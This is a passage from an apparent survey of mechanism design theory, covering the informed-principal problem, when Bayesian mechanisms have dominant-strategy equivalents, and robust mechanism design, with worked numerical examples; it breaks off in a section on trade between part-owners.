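In the car example, a bad car sells for certain at 3, and its owner gains 1. If a good car sells with probability q at a price of 6, the owner of a bad car could copy these terms and gain 4q. This can't exceed 1, so q can be at most 1/4. The owner of a good car then expects to gain 1/4, compared with 1 under full information. Lowering the price and raising q doesn't help her. She values the car at 5, so raising q by a small amount d loses her 5d in expected value, while her expected revenue can rise by at most 2d without tempting the owner of a bad car to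 copy her terms.

The RSW allocation does not depend on the probabilities of the types. If 999 cars in 1,000 are good, the owners of good cars still sell only a quarter of the time, although they would sell every time if all cars were good. Balkenborg and Makris point to this jump as a weakness of the allocation.

### A worker who proposes her own contract

The same calculation applies, with a different instrument, to the earlier job-market example, in which a worker who knows her own productivity proposes terms to an employer. The instrument is a task that produces nothing. A task of level e gives the worker a disutility of e divided by her productivity, so the same level is less burdensome for a more productive worker.

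The following table gives the RSW terms when productivity can be 1, 2 or 3. Each wage equals the worker's productivity, and each task level is just high enough to deter the type below from imitating. The type with productivity 2 gets 1.5 from her own terms and would also get 3 − 3/2 = 1.5 by imitating the type above.

| Productivity | Wage | Task level | Worker's payoff | Payoff if productivity were known |
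|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 |

With only the first two types, the case Mylovanov and Tröger analyse, the separating contract gives payoffs of 1 and 1.5. The alternative is to pool. If the worker has high productivity with probability b, the employer breaks even on average by paying everyone 1 + b and asking for no task, so both types get 1 + b. The less productive worker always prefers this, and the more productive one prefers it when b is above one half.

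### The theorem and its correction

Maskin and Tirole's main theorem is that the equilibrium outcomes of the mechanism-selection game are the feasible outcomes that give every type of principal at least her payoff from the RSW allocation.

Every equilibrium gives each type of principal at least her RSW payoff, because the RSW payoffs are feasible at every belief. Conversely, any outcome that is feasible at the prior and gives each type at least her RSW payoff is an equilibrium outcome, even if another outcome is much better.

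The proof of the converse uses a belief at which no feasible mechanism dominates the RSW allocation. This belief need not be the prior, since Bayes' rule doesn't restrict beliefs after an unexpected proposal. The argument for strong solutions, applied at this belief, shows that every rival mechanism has a response under which no type earns more than her RSW payoff. That response deters every type from proposing the rival mechanism in any equilibrium that gives each type at least her RSW payoff.

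The proof needs such a belief to exist. Maskin and Tirole's original theorem required the RSW allocation to be *interim efficient* at some belief that gives every type a positive probability. Roughly, this means that no other mechanism feasible at that belief would be better for the parties. In the version of his paper published in 2022, Dosis found cases where this isn't enough and replaced it with a stronger condition, interim optimality. Nishimura instead requires that the RSW allocation be undominated for some belief, which may give some types zero probability. An earlier version of Dosis's paper shows that the converse still holds without interim efficiency if the principal may propose only mechanisms in which she alone sends messages.

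### Every equilibrium in the job market

In the job-market example, no feasible mechanism dominates the separating contract when b is below one half. The theorem therefore applies at every prior that gives both types positive probability, including priors above one half.

Let u₁ be the payoff of the less productive worker and u₂ that of the more productive one. To keep the less productive worker from imitating, the other worker's task level must be at least 2(u₂ − u₁), which means that her wage must be at least 2u₂ − u₁. The employer accepts only if the average wage is no more than average productivity:

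b(2u₂ − u₁) + (1 − b)u₁ ≤ 1 + b,

which simplifies to

2b·u₂ + (1 − 2b)·u₁ ≤ 1 + b.

By the theorem, an equilibrium must also satisfy u₁ ≥ 1 and u₂ ≥ 1.5. It must satisfy u₂ ≥ u₁ as well, because the more productive worker can always copy the other worker's terms at no greater cost.

At the separating payoffs of 1 and 1.5, the left-hand side equals 1 + b. When b is below one half, both coefficients are positive, so raising either payoff pushes the left-hand side above the limit, and the separating payoffs are the only equilibrium payoffs.

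When b is above one half, the coefficient on u₁ is negative, so paying the less productive worker more loosens the constraint. The higher pay gives her less reason to imitate the more productive worker, who can then do less of the wasteful task. There are few enough less productive workers for the saving to cover the subsidy. The equilibrium payoffs (u₁, u₂) now fill a triangle with corners at (1, 1.5), (1.5, 1.5) and (1 + b, 1 + b). At b = one half, the triangle shrinks to the line segment from (1, 1.5) to (1.5, 1.5).

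With b = 3/4, the top corner is the pooling equilibrium, with a wage of 1.75. Another equilibrium, on the edge between separating and pooling, offers a wage of 1.375 with no task or a wage of 1.875 with task level 0.5. The less productive worker's payoff is 1.375 and the more productive worker's is 1.625. The employer loses 0.375 on each less productive worker, who make up a quarter of the total, and gains 0.125 on each of the others, so he breaks even on average.

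### The intuitive criterion

The separating contract remains an equilibrium at b = 3/4 because the employer may take any other proposal as a sign of low productivity. In-Koo Cho and David Kreps proposed the *intuitive criterion* in 1987 to rule out equilibria that rest on unreasonable beliefs. Applied to mechanisms, it tests an equilibrium against each unexpected proposal G as follows.

1. Strike out every type of principal who would earn less from G than in the equilibrium, whatever the agent believed and whichever equilibrium of G they played.
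2. Suppose the agent believes that G comes from one of the remaining types. If some remaining type would then earn more from G than in the equilibrium, for every such belief and every equilibrium of G, the equilibrium fails.

This removes pooling rather than the separating contract, even though the separating contract is worse for both workers when b is 3/4. Suppose both types are expected to pool at 1.75, and a worker instead proposes a wage of 1.95 with task level 0.3. The less productive worker would get at most 1.65 from this, so the employer should rule her out and conclude that the proposer has productivity 2. He accepts because he gains 0.05. Pooling fails because the more productive worker gets 1.8 from the proposal, which is more than 1.75.

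The same device rules out every equilibrium except the separating one. In that equilibrium, a proposal that the less productive worker wouldn't imitate must give that worker less than 1, and with a wage of at most 2 it can't then give the more productive worker more than 1.5. Maskin and Tirole proved that whenever the principal alone has private information, only the RSW allocation passes the criterion, whatever the prior. Even if 99% of workers are highly productive, the criterion rejects payoffs of 1.99 for everyone in favour of 1 for the less productive and 1.5 for the more productive.

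Nishimura extends the result to a sale in which the buyer also has private information. In the main example, the seller's good costs her 0 if its quality is low and 100 if it is high. The buyer's taste is weak or keen with equal probability. With a weak taste, he values the low-quality good at 400 and the high-quality good at 700. With a keen taste, he values them at 500 and 800. If he knew the quality, the seller would charge 400 for the low-quality good and 700 for the high-quality good, and would always sell. But if only the seller knew the quality, she would want to charge 700 for the low-quality good too.

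In the RSW allocation, the low-quality good sells at 400 and the high-quality good is priced at 800, which only a keen buyer will pay. A low-quality seller who asked 800 would sell half the time and earn 400 on average, the same as she gets now. The high-quality seller earns (800 − 100)/2 = 350. She could also deter imitation by charging 700 and selling with probability 4/7, but she would then earn only about 343.

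When the probability of high quality, b, is less than 1/6, these are the seller's only equilibrium payoffs. Otherwise she does at least as well, whether quality is low or high, by charging everyone 400 + 300b. When b = 1/2, the price is 550, every buyer accepts, and the seller earns 550 with low quality and 450 with high. This equilibrium is efficient because the buyer always values the good more than the seller does. Average gains from trade are 550, compared with 400 under the RSW allocation.

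Yet the efficient equilibrium fails the criterion. Suppose the seller proposes to sell at 550 with probability 0.9 and otherwise to keep the good and collect a fee of 500. A low-quality seller loses by proposing this, since she gets 545 instead of 550 if the buyer accepts and nothing if he refuses. A high-quality seller gets 455 instead of 450 if he accepts. A buyer who concludes that the quality is high will accept, because he pays 545 on average for an expected value of at least 630, allowing for the chance of not getting the good.

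The buyer's private information makes the general proof harder. His constraints might hold only on average over the seller's types, so that all the types gain by concealing which one they are and none wants to reveal herself. When each party's valuation is a sum of two parts, one depending on the seller's type and the other on the buyer's, Nishimura shows that any such outcome has a counterpart that gives every type the same payoff as before and in which the buyer would report truthfully even if he knew the seller's type. Gains from this kind of concealment therefore cannot sustain the equilibrium.

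Another difficulty is that the direct version of the RSW allocation has a second equilibrium in which both parties always report their low types. A high-quality seller then gets 400 − 100 = 300 instead of 350, so proposing the mechanism doesn't by itself guarantee her RSW payoff. Nishimura solves this problem with a more elaborate mechanism, of a kind devised by Dilip Abreu and Hitoshi Matsushima, in which repeatedly discarding dominated strategies leads players very close to the intended outcome. The theorem on equilibrium outcomes then carries over, and the only equilibria that pass the criterion are those that pay the seller her RSW payoffs, the lowest she can get in any equilibrium.

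A principal might not settle for the worst equilibrium. Under the intuitive criterion, she in effect tells the agent that only a high type would gain from her proposal. Myerson and others instead imagine her pointing out that every type prefers the new mechanism, so the agent should infer nothing from it. On that reasoning, she should propose only undominated mechanisms, and Mylovanov and Tröger's neo-optimum accordingly selects pooling in the job market when b is above one half. Nishimura does not choose between the two arguments, but cites work by Drew Fudenberg and Kevin He in which players' learning over time leads to a criterion stricter than the intuitive one. If trade comes to follow that criterion, high-quality sellers will keep turning away buyers who value their goods more than the sellers do.

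## When can a Bayesian mechanism be replaced by a dominant-strategy one at no cost?

Under private values, the agents' incentives in a dominant-strategy mechanism do not depend on what they infer about the principal. In a large class of problems, every Bayesian mechanism has a dominant-strategy counterpart that gives everyone the same payoffs on average, though not necessarily the same outcome in every case.

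### The same decisions with new payments

The obvious way to look for a counterpart is to keep the decisions and change the payments. Take Myerson's mediator, whose plan for a seller and a buyer kept the seller honest only as long as she didn't learn the buyer's value. Suppose the mediator keeps the same chances of trade and replaces the prices with these payments:

| Seller's value | Buyer's value | Chance of trade | Buyer pays | Seller receives |
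|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1 | 33.33 | 66.67 |
| 0 | 20 | 5/6 | 16.67 | 0 |
| 80 | 100 | 5/6 | 83.33 | 66.67 |
| 80 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A seller with value 0 now gets 66.67 if she faces the keen buyer and nothing if she faces the reluctant one, whether she reports 0 or 80. The same holds for a buyer with value 100, and the other two types lose by lying. Reporting honestly is therefore a dominant strategy for both traders. Each type's expected profit is unchanged, at 33.33 for the seller with value 0 and the buyer with value 100, and zero for the other two.

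Mookherjee and Reichelstein (1992), in *Dominant strategy implementation of Bayesian incentive compatible allocation rules*, studied when a Bayesian mechanism can be turned into a dominant-strategy one by changing only its payments. For the sale of a single object, the condition is that each bidder's chance of winning never falls as her value rises, whatever the others report. Bayesian incentive compatibility requires this only of her chance averaged over the others' reports.

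An auction can meet the second condition and fail the first. Suppose two bidders have independent values, each equally likely to be 10 (low) or 20 (high). Bidder 1 wins with the probabilities in the table, and bidder 2 wins otherwise.

| Bidder 1's value | Against a low bidder 2 | Against a high bidder 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| High | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.7 |

Bidder 1's average chance of winning rises with her value from 0.4 to 0.7, and bidder 2's rises from 0.4 to 0.5. The seller can make honest reporting best on average by charging each bidder a fee that depends only on that bidder's report. Bidder 1 pays 4 for a low report and 10 for a high one, and bidder 2 pays 4 for a low report and 6 for a high one.

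But when bidder 2's value is high, bidder 1's chance of winning falls from 0.6 to 0.4 as her own value rises from low to high. No payments can then make truthful reporting a dominant strategy for her. Reporting a high value lowers her chance of winning by 0.2, a loss worth 4 to her if her value is high and 2 if it is low. The seller would have to offer a discount of at least 4 to get a high bidder to report truthfully, but any discount above 2 would lead a low bidder to report high.

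### The same averages with new decisions

In *Bayesian and Dominant Strategy Implementation in the Independent Private Values Model*, Manelli and Vincent (2010) proved that any Bayesian auction of a single object has a dominant-strategy equivalent when values are private and independent. Two auctions are equivalent in this sense if each type of bidder has the same expected chance of winning and the same expected payment in both. Manelli and Vincent dropped the stronger requirement that the winner be the same in every case.

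In the example, the seller can move probability around the table without changing any bidder's average. She adds e to bidder 1's chance in the low–low and high–high cases and subtracts e in the other two:

| Bidder 1's value | Against a low bidder 2 | Against a high bidder 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.2 + e | 0.6 − e |
| High | 1.0 − e | 0.4 + e |

Every row and column has the same average as before, so bidder 2's averages don't change either. All the entries are valid probabilities if e is between 0 and 0.6. To choose among these tables, pick the one with the smallest sum of squares,

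(0.2 + e)² + (0.6 − e)² + (1.0 − e)² + (0.4 + e)².

The derivative is 8e − 2, so the sum of bidder 1's squares is smallest at e = 0.25, as is the sum of bidder 2's. Bidder 1's chances become 0.45 and 0.35 when her value is low, and 0.75 and 0.65 when it is high. Her chances now rise with her value whether bidder 2's value is low or high, and the same holds for bidder 2.

The seller can then charge a low bidder her value times her chance of winning, and a high bidder the most that still leaves her willing to report high:

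| Bidder 1's value | Pays against a low bidder 2 | Pays against a high bidder 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 4.50 | 3.50 | 4 |
| High | 10.50 | 9.50 | 10 |

When bidder 1's value is high, she earns 4.50 against a low opponent and 3.50 against a high one, and she would earn the same by reporting low. When her value is low, she earns nothing by reporting truthfully and loses 3 by reporting high. The averages of 4 and 10 match the original auction. With similar payments for bidder 2, both auctions earn the seller 12 on average and give the object an average value of 16 to its winner.

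### Why minimising the squares works

Gershkov, Goeree and colleagues (2013) proved the general result in *On the Equivalence of Bayesian and Dominant Strategy Implementation*, starting from a 1991 theorem by Gutmann, Kemperman, Reeds and Shepp. That theorem is related to the mathematics of computed tomography, in which a scanner reconstructs an image from its totals along many lines. Here the row and column averages correspond to those totals.

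To prove this by contradiction, suppose a table minimises the sum of squares, but in some column bidder 1's chance falls as her value rises. Her average chance rises, so her chance must rise in another column. In both columns, we can mix a little of her outcome at the higher value into her outcome at the lower value, and vice versa, choosing the amounts so that the two changes cancel in each average. Mixing brings unequal numbers closer together, which lowers the sum of their squares, so the table was not the minimum.

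In the original example, the seller can move each outcome in the second column a fifth of the way toward the other, turning 0.6 and 0.4 into 0.56 and 0.44. To keep the row averages at 0.4 and 0.7, she then has to move each outcome in the first column a twentieth of the way toward the other, turning 0.2 and 1.0 into 0.24 and 0.96. The sum of squares falls from 1.56 to about 1.49.

The squares are only a convenient choice. Any e between 0.2 and 0.3 makes both bidders' chances rise everywhere. Gershkov and colleagues note that other strictly convex functions also yield a dominant-strategy mechanism.

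### What the theorem preserves

The 2013 theorem covers any finite set of alternatives, so it applies to auctions of several goods, public projects and trade between two people. It has four assumptions:

- each agent's type is a single number;
- the types are independent;
- an agent's payoff doesn't depend on the other agents' types;
- an agent's payoff from each alternative is a constant times her type, plus another constant, plus money.

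Under these assumptions, every Bayesian incentive compatible mechanism has a dominant-strategy incentive compatible equivalent that gives every type of every agent the same expected payoff and generates the same total expected surplus. The designer's expected revenue is therefore also the same. Manelli and Vincent assumed that values come from a continuous range, whereas the later theorem also covers types that take only a few values.

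If the original mechanism satisfies interim participation, the new one also satisfies the stronger condition of ex post participation. The construction takes the expected payoff of an agent's lowest type and spreads it over the other agents' reports in proportion to her chance of getting the good. If that expected payoff is at least zero, so is every share, and higher types do at least as well as the lowest. This step relies on the lowest type gaining least from taking part, which holds when an agent's gain from taking part rises with her type whatever the outcome.

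Replacing a Bayesian mechanism with its dominant-strategy equivalent can greatly change the outcome in a particular case. Gershkov and colleagues consider a regulator who decides which of two firms may use a cost-saving innovation. She blocks it when the firms' savings differ by more than 1/2, because the stronger firm could then drive out the weaker one. Otherwise the firm with the larger saving gets it. If savings are uniform between 0 and 1, the dominant-strategy equivalent gives a firm with saving x the innovation with probability x or 1/2, whichever is smaller. When the savings are 0.8 and 0.2, the original mechanism blocks the innovation, but the replacement gives it to the stronger firm half the time and to the weaker one a fifth of the time. Each firm's expected profit is unchanged, but the stronger firm can now get the innovation in cases the regulator wanted to block.

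With three or more alternatives, replacing the mechanism can change even a type's average chance of each alternative. *Bayesian and Dominant Strategy Implementation Revisited*, an earlier paper by Gershkov, Moldovanu and Shi, gave a counterexample with three alternatives and proved that the stronger equivalence, which preserves these chances, holds with two. In the 2013 paper, the alternatives are a tunnel, a bridge or neither. An agent's incentives depend only on a weighted sum of the chances of a tunnel and a bridge, so the replacement can raise a type's chance of a tunnel and lower its chance of a bridge while keeping its expected payoff the same. This matters to a designer who also cares about people outside the mechanism, such as future users of the crossing.

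### Budget balance and other limits

In the mediator's new plan, the traders' payments don't always balance. When both are eager, the buyer pays 33.33 and the seller receives 66.67, so the mediator has to supply the other 33.33. She gains 16.67 in each of the two cases where only one trader is eager. Since all four cases are equally likely, she breaks even on average, but the original plan needed no outside money in any case. The theorem matches payments only in expectation, so it doesn't guarantee *ex post budget balance*, which requires the payments to add up to zero for every combination of types.

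If we impose that requirement, the traders lose some of the gains from trade. Let q be the chance of trade when only one of them is eager. With no outside money and ex post participation, a seller with value 80 must receive at least 80q from the eager buyer. A seller with value 0 could imitate her, so that seller must also receive at least 80q. By the same reasoning, the eager buyer must gain at least 80q when the seller's value is 0. These two gains can't exceed the 100 that the trade creates, so 160q ≤ 100 and q is at most 5/8. The original plan had q = 5/6, so the average gains from trade fall from 33.33 to 31.25.

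Gershkov and colleagues also show what happens when each of their assumptions fails.

When a bidder's value depends on another bidder's information, *ex post incentive compatibility* is a more natural requirement than dominant strategies. It means that honesty is best for every combination of types if the others are honest. In one example, two bidders each have a signal of 1 or 10, and the object is worth a bidder's own signal plus twice the other's. The best Bayesian mechanism generates a surplus of 16.875, while the best ex post incentive compatible one, which allocates the object by coin toss, generates 16.5.

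When a type has more than one dimension, the loss from requiring dominant strategies can be small. Suppose a seller has two units, and each bidder's values for a first and a second unit are equally likely to be (1, 1), (2, 1) or (5, 3). If the seller always sells both units, the best Bayesian mechanism earns 4.24 and the best dominant-strategy one earns 4.22. The same numbers also apply to a case where each type is a single number but payoffs aren't linear in it.

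The most important condition is that types are independent. Jacques Crémer and Richard McLean give an example with correlated types in which a Bayesian auction takes all of the bidders' surplus but no dominant-strategy auction can.

### Types that differ through a single number

These examples show that the equivalence can fail outside the theorem's assumptions, but not how far the assumptions could be relaxed. Whitmeyer (2026), in *Wherefore BIC = DIC?*, a paper from September 2026, settles the question about preferences for finite problems with independent, private types. He fixes the possible types, the possible prizes and each type's payoff from each prize. He then lets everything else vary, including the number of agents, the alternatives and the probabilities of the types. The equivalence holds in every such environment if and only if the payoff of type t from prize x has the form

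u(t, x) = M(t)·f(x) + m(t) + g(x).

The term m(t) is the same whatever the agent reports, and g(x) is the same for every type, so types can value a change of prize differently only through the single number M(t). When preferences have this form, Whitmeyer groups types with the same M(t) and applies the 2013 theorem; when they don't, he constructs an environment where the equivalence fails.

His counterexample has two agents, each with three equally likely types, and three alternatives, A, B and C. Agent 1 values the alternatives as follows, and agent 2's values are the same numbers with the signs reversed.

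| Type | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 0 | −1 | 1 |

No single number can describe these types. Compared with type 0, type 1 likes both B and C more, while type 2 likes C more and B less.

The mechanism picks these alternatives:

| | Agent 2 is type 0 | Agent 2 is type 1 | Agent 2 is type 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 is type 0 | A | A | B |
| Agent 1 is type 1 | C | A | B |
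| Agent 1 is type 2 | C | A | A |

The agents pay only when agent 2 is type 2. In that case, agent 1 pays 2 if she is type 1 and 1 if she is type 2, and agent 2 pays 2 if agent 1 is also type 2. Each agent then does best on average by reporting truthfully. Agent 1's expected payoff is 1/3 if she is type 1, and every other type of either agent has an expected payoff of zero. The total surplus before payments is 2/3.

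We can see the difficulty with dominant strategies by keeping the same decisions and asking how much better off agent 1 must be as type 1 than as type 0.

- If agent 2 is type 0, type 1 can pose as type 2 and get C, which she values at 1 more than type 2 does. Type 2 in turn can pose as type 0, so she must do at least as well as type 0. Type 1 must therefore be at least 1 ahead of type 0.
- If agent 2 is type 2, type 1 can pose as type 0 and get B, which is worth 1 more to her than to type 0. She must again be at least 1 ahead.
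- If agent 2 is type 1, the alternative is A whatever agent 1 reports, and she need not be ahead at all.

Dominant strategies require type 1 to be at least 2/3 ahead on average, but in the Bayesian mechanism she is only 1/3 ahead. The Bayesian mechanism has to make each lie unprofitable only on average over agent 2's types. A dominant-strategy mechanism must deter the most tempting lie against each type, and that lie varies across those types. Changing the decisions doesn't solve the problem, since Whitmeyer proves that any dominant-strategy incentive compatible mechanism with the same expected payoffs has a surplus of at most 5/9.

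The condition can fail only when there are at least three types and three prizes, because with two of either a single number is always enough. With three or more of each, payoffs drawn at random from a continuous distribution would almost never satisfy the condition. But economists often assume that a type is a value per unit of some good, which satisfies it automatically. And when the condition fails, the result implies only that the equivalence fails in some environment, which may not be the one a particular principal faces.

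### What this means for a principal who hides her type

Manelli and Vincent's theorem and the 2013 theorem both allow the seller to have a private value, and in the 2013 paper she is one more agent. Her private information connects the equivalence to the informed-principal problem.

If a principal hides her type, honesty only has to be best for the agents on average over her types. Where the equivalence holds, though, another mechanism gives every type of every player the same expected payoff, and in it the agents would be honest even if they knew her type. Mylovanov and Tröger (2013) conclude that the agents' uncertainty about the principal's type can't benefit her by loosening the truth-telling constraints. Any gain from that uncertainty must come from the agents' willingness to take part.

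The payments must also balance, because the principal receives what the agents pay. She can ensure this by adding to the agents' payments a fee that depends only on her own type and averages zero. An agent can't influence the fee, so truthful reporting remains a dominant strategy for him. But the fee makes him worse off for some of her types than for others.

The double auction is an example. When a seller's cost c and a buyer's value v are both uniform between 0 and 1, the two trade whenever v is at least c + 1/4. The following mechanism has the same trades and gives every type of both players the same expected payoff. The seller reports her cost. If it is below 3/4, the buyer pays an entry fee of

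(3/4 − c)(1/4 − c)/2,

and may then buy the object at a price of c + 1/4. Once he has paid the fee, his best decision depends only on the price and his own value.

The fee is 0.094 if the cost is 0. It falls to zero at a cost of 0.25, and between 0.25 and 0.75 it is negative, so the seller pays the buyer. The fee averages zero over all costs, and a buyer who has only his prior belief about the cost is willing to take part. A buyer with value 0.2 would refuse if he knew that the cost was 0, because he would be paying 0.094 for the right to buy the good at 0.25, which is more than it is worth to him. A seller with cost 0 earns 0.281 with the fee and 0.188 without it, while her best posted price would earn her 0.25. She therefore gains from the double auction only because of a fee that some buyers would refuse if they knew her cost.

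The advantage disappears in this sale once buyers respond to the proposal, but a gain through participation can remain in other problems, such as trade between two part-owners.

### When the principal doesn't know what the agents believe

So far we have assumed that the principal knows the agents' beliefs about one another. The equivalence shows that she can often get the Bayesian payoff without relying on those beliefs. A second argument for dominant strategies applies when she doesn't know them. It goes back to Robert Wilson, who criticized mechanism design in 1987 for assuming too much common knowledge.

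Bergemann and Morris (2005), in *Robust Mechanism Design*, considered a designer who wants her mechanism to work whatever the agents believe about each other's types, about each other's beliefs, and so on. With private values, if she wants one definite outcome and payment for each combination of types, she has to use dominant strategies. An agent might be certain of any combination of the others' types, so honesty must be best for him against every combination, which is the definition of dominance. The result also holds when payoffs are linear in money and the designer can set any payments, but it can fail if the payments must balance.

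A seller who wants revenue, by contrast, has no fixed outcome in mind and would let the price depend on the bidders' beliefs if that earned her more. Chung and Ely (2007), in *Foundations of Dominant-Strategy Mechanisms*, therefore asked whether she has any reason to ignore those beliefs. Their seller trusts her estimate of how the bidders' values are distributed but knows nothing about what they believe, and she judges each auction by its expected revenue under the worst possible beliefs. A dominant-strategy auction earns the same whatever the bidders believe. Chung and Ely proved that, under a regularity condition on the distribution of values, no auction has higher worst-case expected revenue than the best dominant-strategy auction.

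Their 2004 working version illustrates the proof with two bidders. Bidder 1's value is 4 or 9, and bidder 2's is 5 or 11. The pair (9, 11) has probability 0.1, and each of the other three pairs has probability 0.3. The best dominant-strategy auction sells to bidder 2 at 11 if he reports 11, and otherwise to bidder 1 at 9 if she reports 9. It earns 7.1 on average.

The seller might do better by betting with a bidder who has mistaken beliefs. If bidder 1's value is 4, the chance that bidder 2's value is 11 is really 1/2, but suppose bidder 1 thinks it is 2/5. The seller could offer to pay her 2 if bidder 2's value is 5, in return for 3 if it is 11. Bidder 1 expects to break even on this bet, and the seller expects to gain 0.5. But the seller can't see bidder 1's value. If it is 9, bidder 1 correctly believes that the chance is 1/4. She makes no profit in the auction, so she would report 4 to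 get the bet, from which she expects to gain 0.75. The low type has probability 0.6 and the high type 0.4, so the seller's expected gain of 0.3 from the low type cancels the expected loss of 0.3 to the high type. Chung and Ely made these cancel by setting the low type's belief equal to the average of the two types' correct beliefs, and proved that with beliefs of this kind no scheme beats the best dominant-strategy auction.

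### Objections to the worst-case argument

The regularity condition matters. The 2004 version has an example in which bidder 1's value is 5 or 10 and bidder 2's is 2 or 4. The best dominant-strategy auction sells to bidder 1 at 10 if she reports 10, and otherwise to bidder 2 at 2. When bidder 1 reports 5, the seller would prefer to sell to her if bidder 2's value is 4, but then bidder 2 would win with a low value and lose with a high one, which a dominant-strategy auction can't allow. Whatever the seller thinks the bidders believe, some Bayesian auction earns her more, so a seller who assigns probabilities to their beliefs would never choose dominant strategies here. The example doesn't refute the worst-case argument, though, because the better auction depends on what she thinks.

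The beliefs in the proof are also peculiar, because the bidders could not have reached them by starting from a common prior and learning their own values. In the example with values 4 and 9, no beliefs derived from a common prior would support the conclusion. Chung and Ely reply that a common prior is a strong assumption about what everyone knows, so a seller who wants to avoid such assumptions has no reason to insist on it.

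Tilman Börgers's comment *(No) foundations of dominant-strategy mechanisms* (2019) uses side bets to challenge the worst-case argument for dominant-strategy mechanisms. In an auction with three bidders, the seller lets bidders 1 and 2 bet with each other on whether bidder 3 will report a value above 0.5, and charges each a small fee if both agree to bet. Bidder 3 has no stake in the bet, and the other two can't affect it with their own reports, so honesty in the auction is still best for all three. The seller never earns less than before, and she earns more whenever bidders 1 and 2 disagree enough to bet. The worst case is the same with and without the betting, so the worst-case criterion gives no reason to prefer the betting auction, though a sensible seller would prefer it. The criterion therefore can't justify choosing the original dominant-strategy auction over the one with betting.

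*Revisiting the foundations of dominant-strategy mechanisms* (Chen and Li, 2018) extends Chung and Ely's result beyond single-object auctions, under the condition that, roughly, the same lies tempt an agent whatever the others report. Whitmeyer's counterexample shows how that can fail. Börgers and Li (2018) instead relax dominance. In the mechanisms they call strategically simple, an agent needs beliefs about the others' preferences, but not about the others' beliefs. These include all dominant-strategy mechanisms and many others that can be more flexible in voting and bilateral trade. The additional mechanisms would help an informed principal less if she also plays in the mechanism, because her proposal changes the agents' beliefs about her preferences.

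### Equal revenue guarantees

A seller may also be unsure how the bidders' values are distributed. In *Revenue Guarantee Equivalence between Dominant-Strategy and Bayesian Mechanisms*, Bachrach, Chen and colleagues (October 2026) study a seller who knows only a summary statistic, such as the average of the highest or second-highest value. A seller who knew the full distribution could design the best Bayesian mechanism for it. No mechanism can guarantee more revenue than this seller would earn under the worst distribution that fits the statistic, and they prove that a dominant-strategy mechanism can guarantee that much.

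Suppose two bidders have independent values between 0 and 1, and the seller knows that the second-highest value averages 0.36. A second-price auction without a reserve earns the second-highest value, so it earns 0.36 on average under every distribution with that average.

Suppose that each bidder's value is at least x with probability 0.2/x, for x between 0.2 and 1. This distribution fits the statistic. The virtual value is zero for every value below 1, so by Myerson's formula the seller can profit only from bidders whose value is exactly 1. Each bidder has that value with probability 0.2, and at least one of them does with probability 1 − 0.8² = 0.36, so even a seller who knew this distribution could earn no more than 0.36.

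If the seller knows the average of the highest value instead, she needs a reserve price. The distribution above has an average highest value of about 0.68. But if each value were 1 with probability 0.44 and 0 otherwise, the highest value would have the same average, and a second-price auction without a reserve would earn only 0.19. A fixed reserve doesn't solve this, because many of the values could lie just below it. Bachrach and colleagues show that the seller should draw the reserve at random from a suitable distribution, which guarantees her 0.36 in this case too. They also extend both results to bidders whose values are correlated in an unknown way.

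This result avoids the peculiar beliefs in Chung and Ely's proof, because the bidders share a common prior in the Bayesian benchmark. But the question is different, since the seller is uncertain about values, not beliefs.

Neither result covers an informed principal. Chung and Ely's seller has no private information and places no value on the object, and Bachrach and colleagues set the seller's cost to zero. The equivalence theorems allow the seller to have a private value, but they compare mechanisms at fixed beliefs and don't model how she chooses which mechanism to propose.

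The worst-case argument extends easily to selling to one buyer. If the seller judges each proposal by the worst inference the buyer could draw about her cost, she can't do better than her best posted price. This is because the buyer might infer her true cost, and then no mechanism earns her more.

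## What does a principal lose by insisting on dominant strategies?

A seller with one object and one buyer loses nothing by posting a price instead of hiding her cost. Other principals lose something, and the loss is easiest to measure when there is a single agent. A dominant-strategy mechanism must then be truthful and acceptable to the agent for every type the principal could report, so no type of principal can earn more from it than from the full-information optimum. With private values, the full-information optimum is itself a dominant-strategy mechanism, so her loss is the difference between that optimum and the most she could earn by hiding her type.

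Hiding her type can help the principal only by loosening the agent's truth-telling or participation condition, which then has to hold only on average over her types. In each case below, types are independent, values are private, and there is an equilibrium in which all types of the principal propose the mechanism that hides her type, so the agent can keep his prior belief.

### A buyer with a limited budget

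The simplest case comes from Mylovanov and Tröger (2008). A seller has either one or three units of a good, with equal probability, and only she knows which. She has no use for the good. The buyer values each unit at 1 but has only 2 to spend.

If the buyer knew the stock, the seller would charge 1 for one unit and 2 for three units, since three are worth 3 to him but he can't pay more than 2. If he doesn't know the stock, she can offer everything she has for 2. He gets two units on average, which are worth 2 to him, so he is just willing to accept.

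| Seller's stock | Seller earns, stock known | Seller earns, stock hidden | Buyer gains, stock known | Buyer gains, stock hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 unit | 1 | 2 | 0 | −1 |
| 3 units | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Average | 1.5 | 2 | 0.5 | 0 |

No mechanism can pay the seller more than the buyer's 2, so she has no reason to propose anything else, whatever her stock.

Hiding the stock loosens the buyer's participation constraint. Truth-telling plays no part, because the buyer has no private information to report. A buyer who knew that the stock was one unit would refuse to pay 2 for it. A seller who insists on ex post participation therefore earns 1 instead of 2 when she has one unit, and loses nothing when she has three.

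Hiding her stock helps the seller only because the buyer's budget is limited. A buyer with plenty of money would pay 3 for three units, so the seller would earn 2 on average with her stock known, and hiding it could not raise that average. With the limit, a seller with three units has to leave the buyer a surplus of 1, because the buyer can't pay more. If the stock is hidden, a seller with one unit can collect that surplus.

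If the probability b of three units is at most one half, the buyer will accept a price of 1 + b/(1 − b) for the single unit, as long as he agrees before learning whether one or three units are for sale. At b = 1/4 the price is 1.33. When b is above one half, the seller earns 2 whether she sells one unit or three, and the buyer keeps some of the gain.

### Trade between two part-owners

A budget limit isn't necessary. Mylovanov and Tröger (2014), the published version of their 2013 paper, studies bilateral exchange in which neither party has to own the whole good at the start. If the principal and the agent fail to agree, the agent gets the good with probability α and the principal gets it otherwise. This is equivalent to the agent owning a share α, and the principal a share 1 − α, of something divisible, such as a partnership they want to dissolve. The model also fits a seller of hotel rooms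 in two locations. If a customer refuses her offer, he will find a room in one location with probability α and in the other with probability 1 − α.

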